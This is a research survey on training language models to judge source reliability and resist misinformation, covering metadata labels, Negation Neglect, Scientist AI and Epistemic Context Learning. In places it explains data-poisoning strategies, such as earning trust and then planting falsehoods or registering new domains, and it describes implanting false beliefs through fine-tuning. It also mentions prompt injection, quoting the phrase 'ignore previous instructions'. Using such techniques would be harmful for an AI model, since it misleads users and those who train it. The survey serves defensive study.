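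Rewriting is much safer when a program can check the result, as in arithmetic or code. For disputed claims about the world, a developer would at least need to keep the original text and a list of the changes.

### Attaching the source to the text

Labelling keeps the original text and lets the model learn how to weigh it. The simplest label is a page's web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) introduced MeCo, which puts the address in front of each document and drops it near the end of training so that the finished model also works without one. MeCo sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Putting a suitable address in the prompt improved performance further and reduced harmful output, which suggests that the models had learned what kind of text goes with which address. The paper doesn't examine how post-training affects these results. Speed and general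 performance also don't measure whether a model gives less weight to claims from a gossip site than to claims from a news agency.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label for training text and found that only web addresses helped. Averaged over nine tasks, a model trained with addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Scores for a page's educational quality made no noticeable difference, and neither did labels for its topic and format. Attaching a reliability score instead of an address might still work, because reliability isn't the same as educational quality. But an address has an advantage over any score, because the model can learn what a particular site is like from all of its pages in the training data.

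Labels can also make a model worse at inferring things about a text from its wording. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, in which the researchers knew the hidden features behind each text. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those features from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. A model trained with the web address on every document might likewise learn less well to recognise a press release from its wording, a skill it would need for copies that a list of banned sites misses.

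*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a way to train a model to name its source. Each pretraining document gets a unique identifier, and later training teaches the model to give the identifier along with its answer. Writing examples for every document would cost too much, so the researchers wrote them for some documents and tested the model on others that appeared only in pretraining. An identifier doesn't show whether a source is reliable, but a user or a second program could use it to look up who made a claim and how often that source has been right.

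### Whether a label changes what a model believes

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model learns more from text whose label has proved reliable. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

The first stage trained the model on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. A random six-character string marked each definition as coming from one of two "sources". Definitions from the reliable source always matched the answers, so the answers about xyz described a queen. Definitions from the unreliable source never matched, so one might define "abc" as Socrates when the answers described somebody who had lived in the UK.

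In the second stage, the model read new definitions from both sources, this time without questions. Nothing in this stage showed which source to believe, and all the new definitions were correct. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

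So ordinary training can teach a model to learn more from some sources than from others, even if no one designed it to. This suggests that labeling text by source could help, but the details are less encouraging.

The researchers also varied how often the labels were right. When the reliable source was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed that source's occasional wrong definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional right ones, even though questions and answers in the same data contradicted the wrong definitions. An adversary could exploit this by reporting accurately on subjects like football for years so that models absorb its later false claims.

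The researchers also included a new source, a third string that the model had never seen. In the direct test of names, the model did better on the new source's definitions than on the reliable source's. They couldn't explain this, and the reliable source came out ahead when they merged the two stages into one. But if the new source's advantage holds in larger models, an adversary could escape a bad reputation by registering a new web address.

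The model learned which source was "reliable" only in the sense of agreeing with the rest of its training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could therefore look reliable if enough of the text supports them. Their questions and answers served as ground truth, which ordinary web text doesn't supply.

Finally, the model may not retain which source a claim came from. The researchers trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to detect which string had accompanied an alias's definition. The classifiers succeeded when the alias came before the string, but did no better than chance with the standard word order. The chance-level result suggests that the model gave the unreliable source less weight during training and stored no usable record of the source. If journalists later expose an outlet as a front for an intelligence service,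 a model like this can't revise what it learned from the outlet's stories. It would need something like the document identifiers from source-aware training.

All of this comes from small models and artificial text, and the researchers list testing it on real training data as future work.

### Text marked as false

Recent experiments suggest that when a developer knows a page is false, keeping it in the training text with a note at the top saying so can fail badly.

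In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) invented six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document to warn that it was fabricated. They trained a separate copy of a large Qwen model on the documents for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, some of them indirect. The table shows how often the answers treated the claims as true.

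| What the model had read | Belief in the false claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings and the true version of events, in training | 39.9% |

The warnings made almost no difference in training, although the same model mostly interpreted them correctly when the documents were in its prompt. Repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much either.

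In a smaller Qwen model, belief in claims also rose from 12% to above 97% despite other qualifications, such as labelling the claims as fiction or giving them a 3% probability of being true. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports that the same happened when documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. A developer who labels a page with its origin would be doing something similar.

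*Believe It or Not* (2025) had earlier found that disclaimers at the top of false documents reduced models' belief in only the most outlandish claims. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimers. A developer could therefore confirm that a model understands its labels and still be wrong about what it learns from the labelled text.

Wording made a large difference. When Mayne and colleagues wrote documents that denied the claim within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief fell to 0% for one of the two claims they tested and 7% for the other. A model trained to predict text learns mostly from the words of the article, so an article that says Sheeran won trains it to predict those words whatever warning precedes them, while one that says he did not win trains it to predict the denial.

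It's unclear how far this applies to pretraining. In the LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a commenter asked why models don't treat Harry Potter as real if they ignore such framing. One of the researchers answered that many other documents describe Harry Potter as fiction, and recalled an unpublished test in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. Ordinary denials elsewhere on the web may thus prevent false beliefs that labels fail to prevent. Labels may therefore be least effective for false claims in data voids, where there are no such denials and developers most need labels to work.

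Retracted scientific papers offer a natural test, since journals usually leave the text in place and add a notice. In rough early experiments, the same team found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but correctly identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. These cases are inconclusive because the training data may also have included the original version, without the notice.

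Models might do better if training showed them, over many examples, what a label implies. Krasheninnikov's model saw about a thousand definitions from each source, along with answers that confirmed or contradicted them, whereas Mayne's models each saw one claim and no examples in which the warning made a difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) supports this idea, although its goal was to make models believe false statements as a tool for testing them. The researchers trained a model on documents about many invented facts, each document beginning with its fact inside a special marker. The model then treated new facts inside the marker more like things it had learned in training, and the effect kept growing as the researchers added facts. However, Mayne and colleagues got mixed or negative results when they made a small attempt to teach models what their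 warnings meant.

### Scientist AI: claims and facts in different forms

Scientist AI changes the training objective as well as the text. Its Predictor is trained to estimate whether statements are true, whereas an ordinary model is trained to predict the words of an article, even when the article is labeled. Most of the observed statements used to train the Predictor have the form "this person wrote this".

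Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called the preparation of this text a "truthification pipeline". The 2026 paper calls it epistemic contextualization. The aim is a dataset that contains only true statements, even though much of the original text is false. The pipeline gives each record one of two forms:

- **A communication act** says that a named person or organisation uttered something, and gives the source, the venue and the date. "The Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward" is true, whatever the Earth is doing. The same form handles text that is neither true nor false, since "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'".
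- **A factual observation** states something about the world directly. The paper reserves this form for measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Anything else becomes a communication act by default.

Users can also phrase questions in the factual form. Asking for the probability that "the Earth is accelerating upward" is true should give the model's own estimate, while asking what the Flat Earth Society would say gives an imitation of the Society.

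This leaves the model with few factual observations outside science and mathematics. The paper's solution is to make the model assign a probability to every claim it reads. Whenever the model has to explain why someone asserted X, the possible explanations must include "X is true". Statisticians call such a statement a latent variable, meaning one whose value the data never show directly. Training adjusts the probability the model gives X according to how well it helps explain what people wrote.

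A second component, the Explainer, proposes further latent statements that might account for the record, such as a speaker's motive. The Predictor then estimates how probable each one is. There are too many possible explanations to consider them all, so the system can sample several small sets, have the Predictor evaluate each, and average the results.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a perfect reasoner would reach after starting from some initial beliefs and taking every record into account. If P₀ stands for the initial beliefs and Dₙ for the n records in the dataset, the target for a statement y in a context x is

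Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The Predictor's estimate is Q(y | x). The paper requires a training objective that is zero when Q equals Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise, so a model can't improve its score by saying what people like to hear. The initial beliefs favour explanations with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour facts over imitation, because one fact can explain many records. For example, a collapsed bridge would explain newspaper stories, a new ferry timetable and commuters' complaints. A model that treated each of these as a separate habit of speech would need a much longer description.

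A coordinated campaign is also a short explanation for many records. In principle this is a strength of the design, because "one office runs all 150 websites" explains the Pravda articles better than 150 independent discoveries do. But the model has to infer that the sites are copying, and it faces the same difficulties as copy detectors.

### One news sentence, converted

The paper's requirements are specific enough to convert text by hand, though it doesn't include a full worked example. Suppose an invented newspaper, the Harbour Times, prints this sentence on 4 March: "Rebel rockets destroyed the Orlo bridge on Tuesday, Colonel Brandt said." Brandt serves in the government's army.

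1. Record what the dataset can vouch for, which is that the Harbour Times published this sentence on 4 March. That would be true even if the paper had invented the colonel.
2. Add the claim behind the record. The newspaper asserts that Brandt blamed the rebels, so "Brandt said that rebel rockets destroyed the bridge" becomes a latent statement. That is itself a communication act, so "Rebel rockets destroyed the bridge" becomes another.
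3. Ask the Explainer for rivals. It might propose that the army blew up the bridge to slow the rebels and Brandt wanted to hide this, or that the bridge collapsed by accident.
4. Have the Predictor estimate how probable each explanation was beforehand, and how likely Brandt would have been to blame the rebels under each.
5. Bring in any relevant observation in the factual form. Here a seismometer recorded a single blast at the bridge.

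Assume that the newspaper quoted Brandt correctly, and that the Predictor starts with probabilities of 0.5 for rebel rockets, 0.3 for the army and 0.2 for an accident. Brandt would blame the rebels with probability 0.9 if either they or the army did it, and 0.05 if it was an accident. Multiplying gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.01, which add up to 0.73, so the probability of rebel rockets becomes 0.45 / 0.73 = 0.62.

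A single blast is unlikely from a rocket salvo (0.1), likely from a demolition (0.8) and very unlikely from an accident (0.05). Applying the same calculation again gives the last column.

| Explanation | Before the story | After the story | After the seismometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel rockets | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Demolition by the army | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Accident | 0.20 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

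Brandt's statement nearly rules out an accident but doesn't help decide between the rebels and the army, because Brandt would have said the same thing in either case. The odds between those two stay at five to three until the seismometer reading arrives.

The answer depends heavily on the Explainer. If it had never proposed the colonel's motive, the Predictor might have given only a 5% probability to Brandt wrongly blaming the rebels, whatever had happened. The probability of rockets after the story would then have been 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.015 + 0.01) = 0.95. But an Explainer can find a motive for almost any speaker, and a Predictor that gives every such motive a high probability will discount honest reports, which is blanket scepticism again.

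How the seismometer reading reached the dataset also matters. If it came from the army's website, it is another communication act, and the model has to account for the possibility that the army published a false reading. Asked about poisoned data after the 2025 talk, Bengio said that developers must secure the pipeline and check that text recorded as coming from a web page really came from that page. This check confirms who made a claim, but the claim can still be false.

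### What the paper leaves open, and its replies

The first gap is practical, since someone still has to write the contextualization algorithm and run it on trillions of words. Much web text has no clear speaker. When a blog reprints a ministry's statement without credit, the pipeline will record that the blog said it, which is true but leaves out the most important fact, that the statement came from the ministry. The paper predicts that errors will be rare, and proposes checking data quality and having the model answer more cautiously where errors might occur.

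Someone also has to decide what counts as a fact, and the paper isn't entirely consistent about this. It says that scientific theories should enter as communication acts, so that the model isn't bound by the current consensus. Yet its example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which nobody measured directly, as one reads a thermometer. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested that a first version could treat anything 99.9% of people would agree with as verified, and Bengio replied that a quick early version like this was the plan. That may be harmless for a prototype, but in 1543 the same rule could have put the Sun's motion around the Earth into the factual form, where the model has to treat it as true.

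Most subjects have few factual observations, so the model might never learn to use the factual form properly for politics or history. It might instead give "X is true" the probability that people would say X. Bengio and colleagues reply that the latent statement behind every claim gives the model practice in all subjects. They add that the claim has the same wording whether it appears in a measurement, a translation or a denial, so a consistent meaning is the simplest one to learn. They describe these as assumptions that developers need to test. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this one. He said that the meaning of the latent statements could drift, and that special tests should compare it with the meaning an ordinary language model gives the same words.

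The design also needs informative data. Where the only evidence is conflicting testimony, even a perfect reasoner may remain uncertain, and so should the Predictor. The paper's accuracy results are for data and computing power that grow without limit, and they don't establish how much of either is enough.

Bengio and colleagues defend their assumption that nobody has adversarially curated the records. They believe it would be difficult to select data to produce a particular effect through the model, especially after contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident. They add that a planted claim still has to compete with other explanations. This is a fair answer when other explanations have evidence behind them, but on a topic that only Pravda covers, an adversary can supply every record. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't rule out attacks on the training distribution as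 a whole, or on the program that does the contextualizing.

The formal argument also doesn't cover prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads, such as a web page, contains instructions for the model to follow. Contextualization should help, because the model would receive "this page says to ignore previous instructions" as a fact about the page. The paper presents this as a reason to expect partial protection and leaves testing to future work.

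The paper doesn't address whether a language model might ignore the attribution in its training records, as Mayne's models ignored warnings in the experiments on text marked as false. The paper's Flat Earth record names the speaker first and then gives the full claim after a colon, which resembles those warnings more than the denials that the models learned. Scientist AI might avoid the problem because its Predictor judges whole statements instead of predicting an article's next word. But developers who test the idea cheaply by training an existing language model on contextualized text could encounter it. They could compare this form of record with one that puts the speaker and the claim in a single clause.

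LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a prototype. LawZero's 2 July statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), mentions the experiments that the paper proposes to test its assumptions but reports no outcomes. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. The full design calls for training a model from scratch, but the paper says that fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective and contextualized data could provide early evidence.

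The paper also suggests several tests. Researchers could give the model the same claim as "X is true" and as "this person said X", and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also check that the probability of X stays stable under paraphrase and translation, and that it falls when the probability of a contradictory statement rises. The most demanding test would use subjects on which the model had seen almost nothing but testimony in training, with answers that the researchers had established independently of that testimony.

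## Training a model to judge how reliable a source is

Labels in pretraining text affect what a model learns, but a model also encounters new sources while answering questions. When it can't check a claim, it has to rely on the source's record or on visible marks of quality, such as citations. Developers can teach a model to use both during post-training, because they can build exercises in which they know which source was right.

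Models that haven't been trained to judge reliability make poor use of a source's track record, even when the prompt states it. Both models tested in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* moved substantially towards a source's hint when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25%, which is no better than guessing, or as 0%, which means the hinted answer is wrong.

### Learning from a record of past answers

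Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, taught models to judge other language models, which they call peers. Each exercise starts with a history, usually of five questions and every peer's answers. The model then has to answer a new question after seeing the peers' answers to it.

As on the web, the peers' past answers aren't marked right or wrong. In one example, the first question asks for the first day of spring in the United States. Jack says 1 April, Mary 21 April, Tony 21 May and George 21 March. A model that knows the date can give George credit, then rely on him for a question it can't answer. But a model with false beliefs will give credit to the wrong peer.

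Zhou and colleagues first checked whether ordinary reinforcement learning would teach a model to judge reliability. They used two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and rewarded small models only for correct final answers. They then changed the peers' behaviour on the final question of each test. In the "flipped" test, the peer with the perfect record answered wrongly and the other answered correctly, so a model that relied on the record should do much worse. In the other test, both peers were wrong. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B on mathematics problems (Math500) and coding problems (LiveCode).

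| Final question | Math500, answers only | Math500, with peers' reasoning | LiveCode, answers only | LiveCode, with peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer right, as in training | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Flipped | 62.2% | 81.1% | 67.6% | 89.2% |
| Both peers wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% | 12.2% | 32.4% |

Flipping the peers made little difference, so the model was mostly choosing between the current answers and ignoring the record. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 73.0% to 5.4%. The same model trained without peers scored 64.9%. It had probably learned to assume that one of the two answers was right, because one was right in every training example. The test was small (the percentages fit a set of 37 questions), but a fall from about 27 right answers to 2 is too large to be noise.

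Their solution, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history and writes a judgement of the peers.
2. The model sees that judgement in place of the history, together with the new question and the peers' answers, and gives its own answer.

In the first stage, the model hasn't seen the peers' current answers, so it can't judge the peers by how plausible those answers sound. The split helped even before any training, raising Qwen 2.5-3B from 50.0% to 75.7% on LiveCode with answers only.

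During training, the model ended the first stage by naming the most trustworthy peer, earning a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, it earned a reward for a correct answer. On Math500, when the model saw only the peers' answers, it scored 75.7% if both stages were trained on the final answer alone and 81.1% with the added reward for naming the right peer. When it could also see the peers' reasoning, the model trained with the full method scored 100% on both sets of problems. A perfect score was possible because one peer was always right, so the model only had to identify that peer.

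When the model did everything in one stage, the same reward lowered its accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% on Math500 and from 75.7% to 55.4% on LiveCode. Zhou and colleagues found that the model was using clues in the current answers to decide which peer to name. A reward for judging sources can therefore teach a model to judge their claims instead, unless the developer hides those claims.

### Results with four peers

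The main experiments used four peers and harder multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In the adversarial version, a single Qwen model wrote all the peers' answers, arguing for the correct answer as one peer and for wrong answers as the other three.

Zhou and colleagues trained the two smallest models and ran the larger ones through the two stages without training them. The table shows MMLU-Pro results with the peers' reasoning visible.

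| Model | Alone | With peers but no history | Two stages | Two stages, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

Every model did better with the history than without it. With the history, Qwen 3-4B scored 90.0%, beating the much larger Qwen 3-30B, which scored 81.1% with peers but no history. Gemini 3 Pro answered all 40 GPQA questions correctly when it saw only the peers' answers, though with so few questions, each was worth 2.5 points.

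Training contributed less than it might appear from the table. Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B scored 90.0% and 82.2% in two stages with or without training. Training did help on GPQA, raising Qwen 3-4B from 57.5% to 70.0% and Qwen 3-8B from 47.5% to 52.5%, but Qwen 3-8B still did no better than when it answered alone.

The small models did poorly on GPQA because they often chose the wrong peer. They identified the reliable one only 40–53% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and at least 85% for DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A model needs enough scientific knowledge to grade the peers' past answers, so the method is least useful for models that lack it.

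### What the design assumes

To give these rewards, a developer needs to know the right answers and which peer is reliable. Both are easy to arrange with exam questions, but the developer may know neither when the subject is disputed news.

In the diagnostic and adversarial exercises, each peer is also either always right or always wrong, so a short history is enough to tell them apart. Real sources differ by less. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 60%. Over five questions, the worse source will do at least as well as the better one about 21% of the time, even if the reader grades every answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues also tested a more natural version, in which four different models answered as well as they could. The gains were smaller, and every exercise still included one strong peer.

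The unreliable peers don't appear to coordinate either. In the published example, the three give three different wrong answers to every question. A propaganda network would repeat the same wrong answer, and a model unsure of the facts might take that agreement as a sign of reliability.

Finally, the first stage outputs only a peer's name, without indicating how much better that peer is or on which subjects, so the second stage lacks the numbers it needs to calculate a likelihood ratio. The first stage also doesn't receive the new claim, so its output can't reflect what a source would gain if people believed that claim.

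### When a trusted source changes

In the flipped tests, a reliable source suddenly gives a wrong answer. All five models in the last table did worse on these tests, and all but GPT-5-mini lost more than 20 points. This is good evidence that they were using the source's record, but it also means that a source can earn a model's trust and then use it to mislead the model. In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35.0% on GPQA with answers only, compared with 90.0% when it worked alone.

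Zhou and colleagues also tested larger models on GPQA with every peer giving a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% when it saw only the peers' current answers, but 35.0% when it also had a judgement of their records. Having the model work out its own answer first, and including that reasoning in the second stage, raised the score to 55.0%. The same change raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 45.0% to 65.0%. Both models still scored lower than they did alone.

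These tests cover a sudden betrayal on the last question, but not a source that gets worse earlier, such as a newspaper that changes owners, because each peer's reliability stays the same throughout the history. The training didn't include betrayals either. Zhou and colleagues warn that trusted peers may "later fail or become compromised", and suggest adding adversarial examples to the training.

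### Training on credibility labels

If a source has no track record, a developer can attach a credibility rating to each document and train the model to use it. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* after finding that models such as ChatGPT made little use of ratings in the prompt. They labelled documents as high, medium or low credibility according to how well each matched the question. They then gave GPT-3.5 the right answers, had it write explanations that referred to the labels, and trained small models on these explanations.

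The researchers then tested the models with labels that also reflected a document's age and source. One test used 480 news quiz questions, with fake articles making up to three-quarters of the text. In the hardest version, an untrained Mistral model scored 20.4% without labels and 31.5% with them, while a trained one scored 61.3% with them. The trained model could therefore use a label based on something it had never seen in training. But the labels always used the same words, so it may only have learned to respond to the word "low", regardless of who wrote it.

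Some of the improvement came from practice at answering questions. Pan and colleagues trained one Llama 2 model on the same material without labels or explanations. When given labels in the news test, it scored 38.3%, while a Llama 2 model trained on the labels scored 44.2%. Training on the labels made a much bigger difference for questions about recent events, where the scores were 58.9% and 82.6%.

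The quality of the labels also mattered. On one set of questions that required combining several documents, replacing automatic labels with perfect ones raised accuracy from 34.0% to 62.6%. The perfect labels marked the documents that supported the right answer, and in practice a developer wouldn't know which documents those were.

Discarding documents with low labels worked less well than letting the model read them with their labels. ChatGPT scored 29.1% on the news questions when the researchers removed these documents and 40.8% when they kept them, even though every fake article had a low label. A true article could also get a low label for being old or a poor match, so the filter may have removed some of the evidence the model needed.

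Later systems also depend on the ratings they receive. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses a model to score each document from 0 to 10, and compares this with an ideal case in which Wikipedia text always gets 10 and planted misinformation always gets 1. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's relevance score by a rating for its type of source. On 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. The documents' metadata identified the weak sources, but a site posing as a newspaper would try to avoid being identified this way.

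### Scoring the text itself

A model can also learn to rate a document's reliability from its wording. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained TrueGL, a one-billion-parameter model, to score texts from 0.1 to 1.0. They started with a weighted average of each source's ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (40%), Ad Fontes Media (35%) and NewsGuard (25%). Most of their texts came from highly rated sources, so they generated fake articles and damaged texts in eight ways to create examples with lower scores.

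For each kind of damage, three language models estimate the share of the original information that survives, and the score is multiplied by that share. The table applies some of these multipliers to a text from a source rated 0.9.

| Change to the text | Information kept | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.90 |
| Repeat some words | 95% | 0.86 |
| Reduce words to their stems | 62% | 0.56 |
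| Alter or delete numbers | 50% | 0.45 |
| Replace words with their opposites | 40% | 0.36 |

These scores depend on how clean the text is as well as whether it is true. An accurate article with its word endings cut off gets 0.56, only slightly more than a fluent article with false figures. A model can learn to detect missing word endings without any information about the subject, but it usually needs other evidence to detect a doubled casualty figure.

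On texts from sources it hadn't seen in training, TrueGL's scores were off by 0.09 on average. However, the researchers calculated the correct scores with the same formula they used for the training scores, so this mainly shows that TrueGL learned the formula. Its results on fact-checked claims are better evidence. When Chandra and colleagues counted scores of at least 0.5 as "reliable", TrueGL classified 82% of claims from Snopes and 78% from PolitiFact correctly, four percentage points more than the best comparison system on each.

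*Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes another approach, which needs no source ratings and no articles labelled true or false. Language models check each article for 18 credibility signals, such as whether it cites experts or makes sensational claims. Five signals count in an article's favour and thirteen count against it. A statistical model then weights the signals by how they agree and disagree across many articles, much as truth discovery weights outlets.

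The later version, *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023), uses 19 signals and a Llama 2 model. It measures accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed falsehoods and false alarms. Using the signals gave an average F1 of 0.78 across four collections of news articles, compared with 0.57 for asking the same model directly whether an article contained misinformation. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on articles marked true or false, scored 0.89.

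The ranking reversed when the researchers trained on one collection and tested on another. RoBERTa's score fell to 0.46, while the signals scored 0.75. RoBERTa had apparently learned features specific to each collection, such as the style of celebrity gossip, whereas missing citations and sensational language are common in many kinds of false articles.

A careful liar can avoid these signs. The system missed about 33% of false articles and wrongly flagged 11% of true ones. The false articles it caught showed 7.6 warning signs on average, compared with 0.9 for those it missed. Leite and colleagues warn that publishing which signals work could help people write misinformation that evades detection.

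### Opinions, surface marks and new sources

The main objection to this kind of training is that a model may learn the opinions of whoever supplied the labels, or superficial features that correlate with those labels. This objection applies strongly to TrueGL, which was trained on three companies' ratings and on artificially damaged examples. The credibility signals also involve opinions, since experts decided which features should count against an article. Epistemic Context Learning is less vulnerable because known answers determine which peer is reliable, though its single-stage version still learned a shortcut.

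*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) introduces TrustSwap, which tests whether models that are meant to check claims against evidence rely on source reliability labels instead. The models used the labels sensibly when setting their confidence and deciding whether to search further. But they also based their verdicts on the labels, and reinforcement learning could make this worse. Adding training examples with swapped labels reduced the problem in a four-billion-parameter model without lowering its accuracy. This worked better than changing the reward, and it also helped with a kind of altered label that wasn't in the training data. It is not yet known whether it works for larger models.

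A label should influence the verdict when there is little other evidence, and matter less as evidence accumulates. A model trained only on cases where other evidence settles the question might learn to ignore sources altogether, so the training also needs cases where the source's record is the best evidence available.

There is some evidence that these skills carry over to new sources. Epistemic Context Learning picked the reliable peer at random for each exercise, so a model couldn't learn to always trust a particular peer and had to read the history each time. However, the same models played the peers in training and testing, and the questions in the history came from the same set as the final question. The results therefore don't show whether training helps a model decide how much a source's record on one subject should count on another. Guan studied that question only in models without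 such training.

TrueGL tested its model on unfamiliar outlets, but compared the model's scores with the outlets' ratings rather than with whether their claims were true. A stronger test would train a model on the records of some real outlets, then check its judgments of new claims from other outlets against the facts once they are known.

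## Training a model on the adversary's techniques

Track records and ratings don't help a model assess an anonymous post or a website that appeared last week, so it has to judge the text itself. Several groups have therefore proposed training models on examples of manipulation, in the hope that they will learn to resist it.

Some training datasets mark the propaganda techniques in real articles. Others contain false evidence that one model has written to convince another, or dialogues in which one speaker tries to talk the other out of an answer. A more ambitious design trains two models against each other, with a generator learning to write convincing fakes and a detector learning to catch them. Each gets harder practice as the other improves.

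### Labelled propaganda techniques

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained detectors for six techniques: name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. Their examples came from news articles in which people had marked the phrases that used each technique. *ConspirED* (2025) provides similar labels for traits of conspiratorial thinking in articles about conspiracy theories.

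The detectors had an average F1 of 0.82, but their mistakes show that these techniques are only loosely related to truth. One detector flagged "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving. Another flagged a reporter's account of fans calling a goalkeeper "useless". The detector for doubt (questioning someone's credibility) agreed so poorly with human judges that Jose and colleagues left it out of their analysis. A truth-seeking model has to question credibility all the time, so it would be odd to teach it that doing so is a sign of propaganda. A model that treated all six techniques as signs of unreliability would also discount the account of an angry but accurate eyewitness.

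The labels are more useful for controlling what a model writes. Jose and colleagues asked three models to write propaganda supporting specific statements. A separate detector classified 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. Telling GPT-4o beforehand to be factual and refuse such requests made almost no difference. The researchers then built pairs of articles on the same statement, one propagandistic and one plain, and trained Llama 3.1 to prefer the plain one. The best of three training methods cut the share of its articles classified as propaganda from 77% to 10%, and the average number of techniques per article from 24.1 to 1.8.

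Even the remaining 10% may be mostly false alarms, because the detector also flagged 14% of the articles that the untrained Llama wrote when asked for something other than propaganda. Two people read 50 of the trained model's articles, and each judged at least 49 free of propaganda. But the experiment measured only what the model wrote, not whether it had become harder to fool. The training also doesn't stop a propagandist from using a different model.

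### False evidence written to be believed

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MisBelief, a test built from false claims and fabricated evidence for them. GPT-4.1 drafts the evidence as a planner, criticises it as a reviewer and rewrites it as a refiner. The test has 4,800 false claims, 200 at each of three difficulty levels in each of eight subjects, such as health, politics and sport. Easy claims contradict well-known facts, while hard ones slightly distort a real news story.

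Wan and colleagues tested six models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model rated its belief in a claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The table shows the average ratings for the hard claims.

| Model | Claim alone | With first drafts of evidence | With evidence revised three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
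| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

The first drafts of the evidence had little effect and made some models more suspicious, but the revised evidence raised every model's belief in the claims and moved most ratings past the midpoint of 3. Across all difficulty levels, belief rose by 93% on average. Percentages make the change on easy claims look larger than it was, because the scale starts at 1. For example, GPT-5's rating for easy claims more than doubled, from 1.19 to 2.86, but still leaned towards disbelief.

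Qwen-Turbo's ratings were 23% higher when it reasoned than when it didn't. Ahdritz and Kleiman had found the opposite, that reasoning models were best at ignoring dubious sources. But in their tests, a document's style showed which source was better, whereas MisBelief's revisions remove such clues. Reasoning may help a model notice visible flaws, but when there are none, it may help the model build a coherent story from false premises.

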